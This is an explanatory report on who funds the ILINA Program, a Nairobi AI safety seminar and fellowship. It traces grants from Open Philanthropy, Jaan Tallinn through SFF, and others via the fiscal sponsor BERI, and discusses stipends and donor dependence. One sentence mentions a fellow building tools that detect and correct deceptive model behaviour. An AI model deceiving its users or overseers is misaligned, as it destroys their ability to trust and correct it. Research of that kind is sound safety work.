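# Who funds the ILINA Program

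## What the ILINA Program is and how grants reach it

The ILINA Program is a research and training program in Nairobi, Kenya, for young Africans who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main activities are a yearly seminar and a research fellowship. Much of their content concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company policies that steer how AI develops. All of ILINA's publicly recorded income comes from grants, mostly from funders close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good.

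### The program and its coordinator

Cecil Abungu, a legal researcher, coordinates ILINA. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, a profile from the Institute for Law & AI, he has a first law degree from Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's in law from Harvard, and is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. An older profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, also lists him as a lecturer at Strathmore. His research, which is close to what ILINA teaches, covers liability for highly capable AI and the role Global South countries could play in governing catastrophic risks. At least one grantmaker made its grant to him personally.

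ILINA numbers its editions (4.0, 5.0), which helps to date documents that carry no year. ILINA Program (2024) invited applications for that year's seminar and fellowship after running both for two years, so the first edition was in 2022 and the 2024 edition was the third. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists classes from 23 May to 9 August but gives no year. Its readings include newspaper articles from June 2025, and ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* (2025) confirms that there was an edition that year. A copy of ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* existed by March 2026. In May 2026, ashioyajotham (2026) listed a Junior Research Fellowship at ILINA among current work on *Now*, a personal web page, so the fifth edition is almost certainly the 2026 one.

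The seminar is a twelve-week introductory course. In 2024, undergraduates could attend in Nairobi or join online from anywhere in Africa. Abungu's 2025 syllabus starts with what a computer is and how machine learning works. In the third week it moves to whether the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and then it covers the main tools of governance: companies' safety policies, audits, control over computing power and training data, disclosure, and legal liability. The last three weeks cover how to do social science research. Abungu told participants to expect mostly American and European examples.

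Recent graduates can apply for the fellowship, which adds a research project to the seminar. In 2024 the fellows took the seminar from June to August, then spent at least 20 hours a week on their projects from September to November, with a mentor and a stipend. ILINA wrote that its alumni had gone on to the research fellowship at GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, and to a training program in animal advocacy, among other places. The 2026 edition allows technical work as well as policy work. *Now*, written by one of the fellows, describes building tools that detect and correct deceptive behaviour in a model while it runs, and testing whether they also work in Swahili. ILINA also seems to have research posts outside the fellowship, since *Gathoni Ireri*, a contributor's profile at Tech Policy Press, introduces Ireri as a Junior Research Scholar at ILINA.

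The program's scope has narrowed. In 2024 ILINA wanted people to work on animal welfare and on global catastrophic risk, the risk of a disaster that would harm humanity worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. By August 2025 it described itself on its home page, *ilinaprogram.org*, as a platform for Africans to learn, do research and take action on AI safety, and the description no longer included the other subjects. An early grant may therefore have funded a broader program than today's.

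### The funders

The records of four grantmaking bodies bear on ILINA's income.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large US grantmaker. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One of Open Philanthropy's teams funds what it calls capacity building, which means bringing more people into work on global catastrophic risks and supporting those already doing it.

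The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds and organises the evaluation of applicants. The money comes from donors concerned with risks to humanity's future, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund collects donations and makes grants, often small ones to individuals and local groups, to build up the effective altruism movement. The fund has itself relied on Open Philanthropy. In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) expected it to give away more than $5 million that year, but it received $1.4 million in donations from January to November. They reported a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy towards the gap. Open Philanthropy's employees later stepped down from the fund's leadership, which Zhang (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, attributed to a wish for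 more diverse funders.

Manifund is a website where people post funding requests and others discuss and fund them in public. ILINA's request there is for its Junior Research Fellowship.

### How a grant travels

A grant to ILINA can involve four parties. A donor provides the money, a grantmaker recommends how to give it, a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that administers grants for a project) receives it, and the program spends it.

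The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the results of a Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round. For ILINA's grant, it lists Jaan Tallinn as the source of the money, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) as the receiving charity, and "General support of ILINA Program" as the purpose.

SFF arrived at that entry by having twelve evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at the organisations that had applied. A procedure called the S-Process turned their estimates into proposed sums, and Tallinn could make final adjustments. SFF warned that some of the resulting recommendations might never become grants, if Tallinn found them too difficult or time-consuming to complete. An entry in the list is therefore strong evidence that Tallinn meant to pay, but somewhat weaker evidence that the money arrived.

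Open Philanthropy's grants can follow a similar path, as its funding for a different fellowship shows. In 2025 it recommended two grants totalling $380,800 to the University of Chicago and BERI for a summer program on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025), published by the donor, Good Ventures, records the university's share as $244,728. That leaves $136,072 for BERI, more than a third of the total, which the university's entry does not include.

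Grants go through a sponsor because this makes it easier for US donors to give. They can deduct gifts to a charity with 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for American public charities, and a US foundation can give to one with much less legal work than it would need for an unregistered project or a foreign body. A sponsor also saves a small program the cost of an accounts department. According to *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide from New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, a sponsor may take on bookkeeping, tax filings, payroll, insurance and legal advice.

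### BERI as fiscal sponsor

The evidence that BERI sponsors ILINA comes from SFF's record and from Abungu. In a comment under the Manifund request, written by about April 2026, Abungu asked how to get the money to "our fiscal sponsor (BERI)".

BERI is a US public charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017. It became known for helping university researchers who work on existential risk, and EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes these services as free. BERI's 2023 call for new university partners listed buying equipment and software and hiring outside experts as typical examples of its help. BERI also sponsors projects, and *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists it as a fiscal sponsor. Its 2026 home page offers university partners and sponsored projects financial management, human resources, grant administration and help with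 compliance, and reports more than $33 million in program spending since 2017.

It is unclear whether ILINA pays for this. According to NYLPI, sponsors typically charge an administrative fee based on the donations they receive for a project. BERI lists no fee on its home page or transparency page. It gives university groups free services, but that doesn't show what terms it offers sponsored projects. If BERI does charge ILINA, the program has less to spend than the grant totals.

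It is also unclear when BERI began sponsoring ILINA. SFF's 2025 round is the earliest dated record that connects the two organisations, so it is uncertain how ILINA held its money for the 2022 to 2024 editions. Abungu may have received it personally, as he did with Open Philanthropy's funding, or BERI may already have been the sponsor and no funder had reason to mention it.

BERI shares some donors with the projects it serves. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry, it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF. Tallinn, who funds ILINA through BERI, has therefore also funded BERI's own operations.

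### General support, project support and grants to a person

A recipient can spend a general support grant on any of its work. Open Philanthropy once gave BERI $150,000 in general support. Project support is for a specific project. For example, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave a Cambridge group $50,450 to pay ten fellows on a summer research program.

SFF's list gives the purpose of a grant as "General support" when the organisation is its own charity. ILINA's entry adds "of ILINA Program" because the money goes to BERI, ILINA's fiscal sponsor, and BERI may not use it for its other work. Abungu can spend the money on any part of ILINA's work, including stipends, salaries, rent or the seminar. The Manifund request is much closer to project support, since ILINA asked for money for fellows' stipends and travel.

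A grant can also go to a person. Open Philanthropy recommended one to Cecil Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority) for undergraduates and recent graduates from across Anglophone Africa. Funding a person suits a project that is not yet a legal entity, but it makes the money harder to trace. Open Philanthropy did not name ILINA in its description of the grant, so a search of its grants for "ILINA" would miss this one. The fellowship is very probably ILINA, but this is an inference from the matching organiser, region and kind of participant.

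### What evidence there is

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. Funders' records are the best evidence for who gave money, how much and on what terms, because funders know this firsthand, but they contain little about what happened afterwards. ILINA's own calls, syllabuses and funding requests describe what the program does and what it wants money for, but seldom mention who is paying. Abungu's comment on Manifund is unusual in covering both the program's work and its funders.

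No accounts from ILINA have been found, nor has an annual report showing income and spending by year. Its website may still list funders somewhere. In August 2025, the external links on its home page led to social media and to articles at two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, and none led to a funder.

The sponsor's records are fuller but do not fill the gap. BERI's *Transparency*, last updated in July 2025, has annual reports and audited accounts only up to 2023, before SFF's grant round. BERI has since filed a tax return for 2024, which Charity Navigator's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* uses for its rating, but such a return covers the whole charity, including all its projects. BERI also names donors only with their permission and combines the rest into a single line for each year. Someone could therefore have given to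 ILINA through BERI without any public record of the gift.

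## What the funders' records show

Between 2021 and 2026, five funders made or listed awards to ILINA or to its coordinator, Cecil Abungu. Open Philanthropy's $294,000 award in 2022 and Jaan Tallinn's $369,000 award in 2025 account for nearly all the money that funders have disclosed for the program. The others are a small grant for an earlier course, a grant for a book, and a funding request on Manifund whose amount is unknown.

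### A course for African students, 2021

The earliest grant predates ILINA. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund awarded Abungu $5,000 sometime between May and August 2021. According to Daniel and colleagues, the money was to pay Abungu for his work and cover the final meeting of an "EA course designed for privileged African university students". They did not name the course or explain the word "privileged".

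The award was a very small part of a batch of 42 grants worth $1.7 million. Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, evaluated it along with six larger grants to local organisers, which ranged from $11,837 for an organiser in Malaysia to $46,800 for one in Boston. The fund's managers talked to these applicants and reviewed their plans. They approved 71% of all the applications they considered in full, so the grant shows some confidence in Abungu but doesn't show that he beat strong competition.

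The course looks like a forerunner of ILINA, which began the next year with the same organiser and also taught African students. But no document connects the two, so the $5,000 does not belong in a total of ILINA's funding.

The fund may have had a reason not to become a regular supporter. In the same report, Daniel and colleagues announced a tentative rule that the fund would not normally support organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to apply for more. They worried that such an organisation could end up with more money than Open Philanthropy intended. The rule did not apply to individuals and allowed exceptions, so it would not necessarily have ruled out ILINA.

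### Open Philanthropy's grant, 2022

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu, almost sixty times the size of the first one. It was to fund a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for "advanced and recent undergraduates" from across Anglophone Africa. Although ILINA now works entirely on AI safety, Open Philanthropy titled the grant "Effective Altruism Fellowship in Africa" and put it in its budget for growing the effective altruism community, rather than in its separate category for risks from advanced AI.

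Open Philanthropy did not name ILINA, but the details of the grant fit the program. The program first ran in the year of the grant. For its third edition, it invited undergraduates and recent graduates from Africa (ILINA Program, 2024), almost the same group as in Open Philanthropy's description. The topics included animal welfare, pandemics and AI, which are also common in effective altruism.

The main alternative is that the grant was for the AI Futures Fellowship, since CSER's *Cecil Abungu* lists Abungu as an adviser to it. But an adviser is unlikely to receive a grant for organising a fellowship, and the same profile lists him as ILINA's coordinator. ILINA also named the AI Futures Fellowship among the programs its alumni had gone on to, so the two were separate. The match would be wrong only if Abungu had organised a second fellowship for African students at about the same time, and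 there is no sign of one.

Open Philanthropy made the African fellowship's grant to Abungu personally, even though it was already funding other projects through BERI. In April 2022 it made three such grants to BERI, including about $1 million for a program that trains AI safety researchers. The most likely explanation is that BERI was not yet ILINA's fiscal sponsor, though Open Philanthropy may have preferred to fund Abungu directly.

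Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made no known later grant to Abungu or ILINA. The public description of a later grant through BERI would probably have named the program. When Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 to BERI for the InterACT Laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with people, it named both the laboratory and its leader. However, the 2022 grant shows that its descriptions can't be relied on to include such details.

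### The FTX Future Fund's grant for a book, 2022

In May 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed a $160,000 grant to Abungu for a book on longtermist currents in African thought, meaning ideas in African traditions about what people owe to future generations. The fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. The fund's original grants database is offline and the Internet Archive has copies of only parts of it, so this grant is harder to check than those from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

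This money was for Abungu's own scholarship. CSER's profile lists traditional African thought on the long-term future among his research subjects, alongside AI governance and algorithmic discrimination. Grants in Abungu's name totaled $459,000 by 2022, but more than a third of that was for the book.

It is also unclear whether he ever received the money. The fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million in its first year, and by September it reported awards of $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy that November. The news report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes researchers who never got the money the fund had promised them, and others who were trying to return grants before a court could order them to. The six months between Abungu's listing and the bankruptcy were enough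 time for a payment, but no source shows one.

### Jaan Tallinn's grant, 2025

ILINA's largest known grant came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give $369,000 to the charity BERI for ILINA's general support. Unlike Open Philanthropy, the fund named ILINA in its records.

The sum came out of the S-Process, in which evaluators express their estimates as marginal utility functions, which are curves showing how the value of the next dollar changes as an organisation receives more. An evaluator might judge that the first $100,000 for a small fellowship would do a great deal of good, the next $100,000 half as much, and anything further very little. Evaluators draw these curves for the applicants and can revise them after discussion with each other. Tallinn draws curves for the evaluators, showing how much he wants to rely on each one's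 judgement as that person's share of the budget grows. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money. Roughly speaking, each evaluator's next dollar goes wherever that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.

In 2025 SFF divided its twelve evaluators into three tracks. The Main Track had six, and the Fairness and Freedom Tracks had three each. SFF also created an artificial evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", by averaging the curves of all twelve with equal weight. An organisation's total was the sum of what the three tracks and the artificial evaluator recommended. For ILINA the figures were:

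- Main Track: $203,000
- Fairness Track: $79,000
- Freedom Track: $0
- Synthetic Mean Recommender: $87,000

The Main Track supplied 55% of ILINA's total, but the Fairness Track gave ILINA the largest share of its own budget, 4.4% of the $1.8 million it recommended, compared with 1.4% for the Main Track. Applicants could ask for consideration by a specialised track, but evaluators in all three tracks could consider any organisation with an approved speculation grant, an early award that SFF makes before a round ends. ILINA had such a grant, so its Fairness Track funding does not show that it had presented itself as a fairness project.

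The zero from the Freedom Track is weak evidence of disapproval. SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an organisation can do well even if other evaluators give it nothing. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, got nothing from the Fairness Track, and GovAI got nothing from the Main Track. Evaluators who objected to a recommendation could also disown it publicly, but ILINA's entry doesn't have the asterisk SFF used to mark this.

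ILINA's speculation grant was $210,000. SFF counts such grants towards the final recommendation, so the $369,000 recommended for ILINA included this grant and left $159,000 to pay. Adding the two published figures to get $579,000 would count the speculation grant twice. If a speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, the recipient keeps the grant and gets nothing more. That happened to the Center for AI Safety, which had a speculation grant of $433,911 and a final recommendation of $289,000.

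When SFF announced the round's results, the funder had almost certainly paid out ILINA's $210,000 speculation grant, while the $159,000 was still pending. SFF had by then distributed $6.15 million of the recommended money through speculation grants. Only about $50,000 in ordinary speculation grants was still unpaid, which is less than ILINA's grant. Another $880,000 was in speculation grants that had become matching pledges, but ILINA had no such pledge. SFF's warning that some recommendations might never become grants therefore mostly concerns the $159,000. SFF added that it might still change details such as a grant's fiscal sponsor or purpose.

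None of ILINA's grant was a matching pledge, so ILINA did not have to raise money from other donors to receive it. Under matching pledges, which were new in 2025, Tallinn promised to add between 25 cents and $4 to each dollar that an organisation raised elsewhere before a deadline, up to a limit. Organisations chose their own rate. GovAI had to raise nearly $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. SFF hoped that the pledges would bring in other donors and make recipients more independent, and the S-Process gave organisations that accepted one a boost in its evaluations. ILINA was recommended without this boost.

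SFF recommended $34.33 million in total in the round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, and ILINA's share was about 1.1%. About two-thirds of the 88 entries in SFF's list were for sums smaller than ILINA's, including $141,000 for BERI's collaboration with a research centre at Berkeley.

After the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published a second list, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), to tell other donors where more money could be useful. For this list, SFF simulated what would happen if the budget grew by $5 million or $15 million. ILINA appears not to be on it. Two entries have BERI as the receiving charity, but their places in the alphabetical order match the Berkeley collaboration and the Oxford China Policy Lab, which both also receive SFF money through BERI.

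An organisation qualified for the second list if the simulation increased its funding by at least $100,000 or by at least 10% of its original request. If ILINA is absent from that list, even a much larger budget would have brought it little extra. The evaluators may have thought $369,000 was nearly as much as it could use well, or they may have preferred to spend the additional money elsewhere.

### The Manifund request, 2026

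ILINA's latest known funding is for its Junior Research Fellowship. By about April 2026, a Manifund user had replied that the funding request was approved, welcoming "more diverse fieldbuilding". Abungu asked how to send the funds to BERI, then wrote that he had worked it out.

These comments suggest that ILINA had money in its Manifund account and was about to transfer it, since Abungu would otherwise have had little reason to ask the question. They do not show whether BERI received the money, how much there was, or who gave it. Another user, Tzu Kit Chan, wrote of trusting Abungu and "betting on the founder", which may have accompanied a donation or may only be an endorsement. ILINA stated the stipend for each fellow but not how many fellows it would select, so the cost of its plan is also unknown.

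### What the grants add up to

Open Philanthropy's $294,000 and Tallinn's $369,000 total $663,000, the best available figure for what funders have disclosed for the fellowship and program. A funder has tied the $369,000 to ILINA by name, and SFF's figures indicate that $210,000 of it had been paid out by the time of the announcement. Including the $294,000 depends on the inference that the African fellowship was ILINA.

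The $663,000 excludes the Manifund money and any private gifts through BERI, so it is not the program's total income. It would also be too low if ILINA received anything in SFF's other rounds or from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and is a sister fund of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. It would be too high if Tallinn never completed the second part of his grant.

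The total also doesn't show how much ILINA had in any one year. No known grant for the program falls between April 2022 and SFF's 2025 round, yet ILINA ran editions in 2023 and 2024 and promised to pay its 2024 fellows. Open Philanthropy's grant might have lasted that long. Spread evenly over the first three editions, it would have provided $98,000 for each. Or ILINA might have had another funder in those years whose support is not on public record.

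The table lists all five awards, including the two that are outside the total because they were for other work.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | Cecil Abungu | $5,000 | Course for African university students | Funder's record; probably a forerunner of ILINA |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Cecil Abungu | $294,000 | Research fellowship for students and recent graduates in Anglophone Africa | Funder's record; very probably ILINA, but not by name |
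| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Cecil Abungu | $160,000 | Book on longtermist currents in African thought | Original list offline; payment unknown; not program money |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | BERI, for ILINA | $369,000 | General support | Funder's record names ILINA; $210,000 almost certainly paid, $159,000 pending at the announcement |
| By about April 2026 | Unknown, through Manifund | ILINA, through BERI | Unknown | Junior Research Fellowship | Approved, according to a comment; payment likely but unconfirmed |

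## What the money pays for and what reliance on a few funders means

Fellows' stipends are the only part of ILINA's spending for which the amount is known. The stipend rose from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026, and ILINA has asked for enough funding to raise it to $12,000.

### Stipends and other costs

The three figures are hard to compare because the editions differ in length. According to One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*, fellows that year had to set aside at least five hours a week for the seminar and 20 for their projects, or about 320 hours in all. *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on the Effective Altruism website, lists a project phase for 2026 that is a month longer, from August to November, and again takes at least 20 hours a week. If the seminar still takes five hours a week, a fellow now works about 410 hours,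 and the hourly rate has risen by only about a tenth.

The $12,000 would be a much bigger rise. In its Manifund request, ILINA described this as a more competitive stipend, in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI, and also asked for money for conference travel and co-working. The closest African comparison is the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* in Cape Town, which offers $3,000 a month for three months, with housing and workday meals.

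| Fellowship | Stipend | Approximate hours | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | 320 | $11 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $5,000 | 410 | $12 |
| ILINA, at the rate in the Manifund request | $12,000 | 410, if the hours stay the same | $29 |
| Cape Town | $9,000, plus housing and meals | 520, assuming a 40-hour week | $17 |

ILINA's request did not state the hours, so it may be planning a longer or more intensive fellowship. If not, it would be paying well above the Cape Town rate, perhaps because it is comparing itself with fellowships in Britain and the United States. It is unclear whether the money is for the 2026 fellows, who applied for a $5,000 stipend, or for a later group.

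Jaan Tallinn's $369,000 would cover at most 30 stipends of $12,000 or 73 of $5,000. The real number is lower in both cases because ILINA has other expenses. For the Cape Town program, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the full cost of a fellow at about $20,500, of which the stipend is 46%, accommodation 10%, and research managers' salaries 9%. If stipends were the same share of ILINA's costs, Tallinn's grant would pay for 14 fellows with $12,000 stipends.

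ILINA probably spends less on housing than Cape Town does, since its fellowship is remote with occasional meetings, but it probably has to pay its Junior Research Scholars. One of them, Grace Chege, spoke on a panel in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025).

### How the research priorities changed

Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant was for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism. By 2024, the ILINA Program was inviting fellows to work on AI governance, technical AI alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risks.

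Animal welfare was a substantial part of that edition. The ILINA Program's *2024 ILINA Fellowship* has six sets of research questions on it, including how Global South countries could prevent the growth of intensive farming and what people there think about farmed animals, fish and insects. ILINA called farmed animal welfare "one of the more impactful areas you can work on".

A year later, ILINA Program's governance questions were all about AI. The aim of its 2025 list was to prevent catastrophic or existential harm, and biological risk remained only as the danger that advanced AI could help someone carry out a large attack. Two of the six items concerned the Global South: how to make governments there worry more about existential risk from AI, and what those governments and their people could do to steer AI development towards safety.

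The ILINA Program listed seven governance areas for "ILINA 5.0", the 2026 edition, and put African AI policymaking first. A fellow could, for example, collect data on how AI affects African countries and turn it into advice for their governments. Two more areas are the influence of EU law in the Global South and risks specific to Global South countries. The other four are whistleblower protection, tests of how people could misuse AI, AI agents, and legal doctrine.

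ILINA changed more between 2024 and 2025, when it dropped whole subjects, than between 2025 and 2026, when it kept the same aim but gave more attention to African questions. Even its work on African policymaking is supposed to serve "AI safety objectives".

### Whether funders drove the change

ILINA narrowed its scope to AI in the same year that it won its largest known grant, which is consistent with influence by funders. Most of the organisations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list for that round work on AI. SFF's home page says that its funders' priorities play "a guiding role" in its recommendations, though evaluators may support work outside them and sometimes do. An applicant who reads this has a reason to emphasise AI even if no funder asks for it, and grant records would not show this kind of influence.

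But ILINA may simply have moved closer to what its coordinator, Abungu, knows best. His research already covered the governance of catastrophic AI risks and, more recently, liability for highly capable AI, which is also one of the legal questions for 2026. Neither CSER's older profile of him nor LawAI's newer one mentions animal welfare.

The field around Abungu was growing too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors from 14 institutions, and he is one of them. A program for young African researchers could well have turned to AI, and then to African policy, because that was where it could find mentors, collaborators and jobs.

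Abungu's interests do not explain why ILINA left out algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of groups of people by automated systems. Both profiles list it, but ILINA included the topic in neither its 2025 questions nor its seven areas for 2026. The omission could reflect what donors to catastrophic-risk work want, but ILINA could equally have chosen to avoid a subject that many other organisations already cover.

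Some evidence also suggests that funders left ILINA free to choose some of its own work. Open Philanthropy made its 2022 grant to build the community working on global catastrophic risks, yet two years later ILINA was still recruiting people to study farm animals. If the grant money lasted until then, it did not prevent that recruiting.

The funders probably shaped ILINA more by choosing to fund it than by directing its work. They backed an organiser who already shared their concern about catastrophic risks, so he and they would often have wanted the same program. The move towards African policymaking is the hardest part to attribute to them, because it makes ILINA less like the American and British programs they also fund.

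### The arguments about dependence

Relying on a small group of donors is a worry partly because those donors can set the agenda. If nearly all the money for a field comes from people who fear the same risks, young researchers will learn to study those risks, even if others matter more where they live. This can happen without anyone ordering it, because a graduate in Nairobi who needs a stipend will propose a project that is likely to win one.

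Some African researchers have made a broader version of this argument. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a discussion with the researcher Scott Timcke that ended with a call for Africans to act on AI safety themselves and not wait for the Global North to impose solutions. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings fellow who moderated the panel with ILINA's Grace Chege, made a similar point in AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. She welcomed the hub, a new research centre, as a chance for Africa to define what AI safety means in its own context. Their argument applies to any African program that gets its money and most of its examples from abroad, though neither Timcke nor Okolo was criticising ILINA or effective altruism.

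The other worry is that like-minded donors could leave together. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, have fortunes with different origins, so a financial loss for one need not affect the other, but a change of opinion could affect both. If people in effective altruism came to think that introductory fellowships do little good, or that AI is moving too fast for training programs to matter, several of ILINA's likely funders might lose interest at once.

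Tallinn's grant is for general support, so ILINA can spend it even on subjects he would not have picked. SFF also changes its evaluators regularly, which makes it harder for any one person to steer a recipient. But this freedom is temporary, because ILINA will eventually need more money and will then have to persuade a new set of evaluators that it spent the last grant well. The grant also came without a matching pledge, so ILINA had less reason to look for new donors.

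A small group of specialist funders may also be better than a large group of uninformed ones at judging this kind of work. When AI Safety Camp, an online program in which beginners do research projects, was short of money, a commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* put the chance that funders had "some good reason" to decline at more than 30%. A former participant disagreed, writing that MATS, a better-funded program for AI safety researchers, could not have replaced the camp for them. With few funders, an applicant can't get a second opinion, and an outsider can't easily tell a sound rejection from a mistake.

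The best argument for the donors is that few others pay for this work. If so, without money from effective altruism there would be no ILINA, rather than a more independent one.

### What happens when a funder leaves

Open Philanthropy's funding of FABRIC, a Czech organisation that runs camps where talented young people discuss rationality, is an example of a planned exit. According to *FABRIC general support*, Open Philanthropy once recommended $1,436,000 over two years, or $718,000 a year. After further support in February 2024, it recommended a final $582,000, which *FABRIC general support 2024* calls an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support.

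The next known grant was far smaller. In 2025 SFF recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, of which $75,000 was a matching pledge. At the spending rate implied by the exit grant, the full $85,000 would last less than two months, and the $10,000 that came without conditions would last about six days. FABRIC may have had other income or cut its costs, so it did not necessarily have to close. But even with a year's notice, it did not get a comparable sum from SFF, the other large funder in ILINA's records.

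After a similar exit, with one year of money, ILINA could finish the current edition of its fellowship but would have to decide within a few months whether to recruit for the next one. Applications for the 2026 fellowship closed in February, and the projects run until November.

AI Safety Camp had no such notice. Some of its grants had come from FTX. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers wrote that they had frozen $255,000 in case the bankrupt company's creditors demanded it back. They also froze a year's salary for three staff. One of the three had to leave, and the other two ran the next edition as volunteers.

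The camp survived, and in 2025 SFF recommended $200,000 for it, more than half of it as a matching pledge. In a later appeal on Manifund, the organiser Remmelt Ellen wrote that stability "is not sexy" but determines whether an organiser can plan for the long term or has to improvise.

ILINA may already have lost a major funder, since Open Philanthropy has made no known grant to it after 2022. If so, Tallinn replaced it, though he came from the same circle of funders. Tallinn's giving was likely to continue. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds, after recommending $34 million in 2025.

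### Whether other money exists

African governments are an unlikely source of funding for now. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied speeches, press releases and national strategies for *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* and concluded that these governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. The two authors thank attendees of an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their thinking, so they are not entirely outside observers. Kenya has since shown more interest. In September 2026 its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the country was working on an international declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. But Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) focuses on diplomacy and protecting children, and mentions no money for research.

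Foundations outside effective altruism also fund technology policy in Nairobi. The Ford Foundation approved $200,000 for a technology-law centre at Strathmore University, whose law school Abungu attended. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* lists a three-year term, from October 2025 to September 2028. That is about $67,000 a year, less than the $72,000 ILINA would need for six fellows at $12,000 each. The centre benefits from knowing its income three years ahead, but it is part of an established university, and the grant is for research on the law of online communication, not on catastrophic risks.

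Other grants are further from ILINA's work, which studies how AI could go badly wrong. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 for a Nairobi organisation to support the responsible use of AI in areas such as health and farming.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, the centre that Okolo welcomed, is a much closer match. According to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, the University of Cape Town leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, and its funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign office. Its funding shows that aid agencies will pay for AI safety research in Africa, at least when it is defined broadly enough to include disinformation.

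ILINA has connections to this funding. Abungu's co-authors on *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* included researchers from the Global Center and the Canadian agency, and the organisers of the Cape Town fellowship named ILINA as a partner for work on AI risk in Africa. ILINA's new emphasis on African policymaking should also be easier to explain to an aid agency than its 2025 questions on existential risk.

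For a group without such connections, even small sums can be hard to raise. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer initiative, taught 40 people from across the region in 2025, and 22 of them completed the course. Its founders paid for everything themselves. In her appeal, *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, co-founder Mercy Kyalo asked for $5,000, the same as one ILINA stipend in 2026, to keep the group going and finish its learners' projects. By 30 January 2026, nobody had offered anything towards even the $500 minimum. The appeal closed on 28 February, and it is unclear whether any money came in before then.

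One unfinished appeal is weak evidence about a whole region. But ILINA asked for more than twice as much per fellow on the same website and won approval. Abungu's record with funders is one likely reason for the difference.
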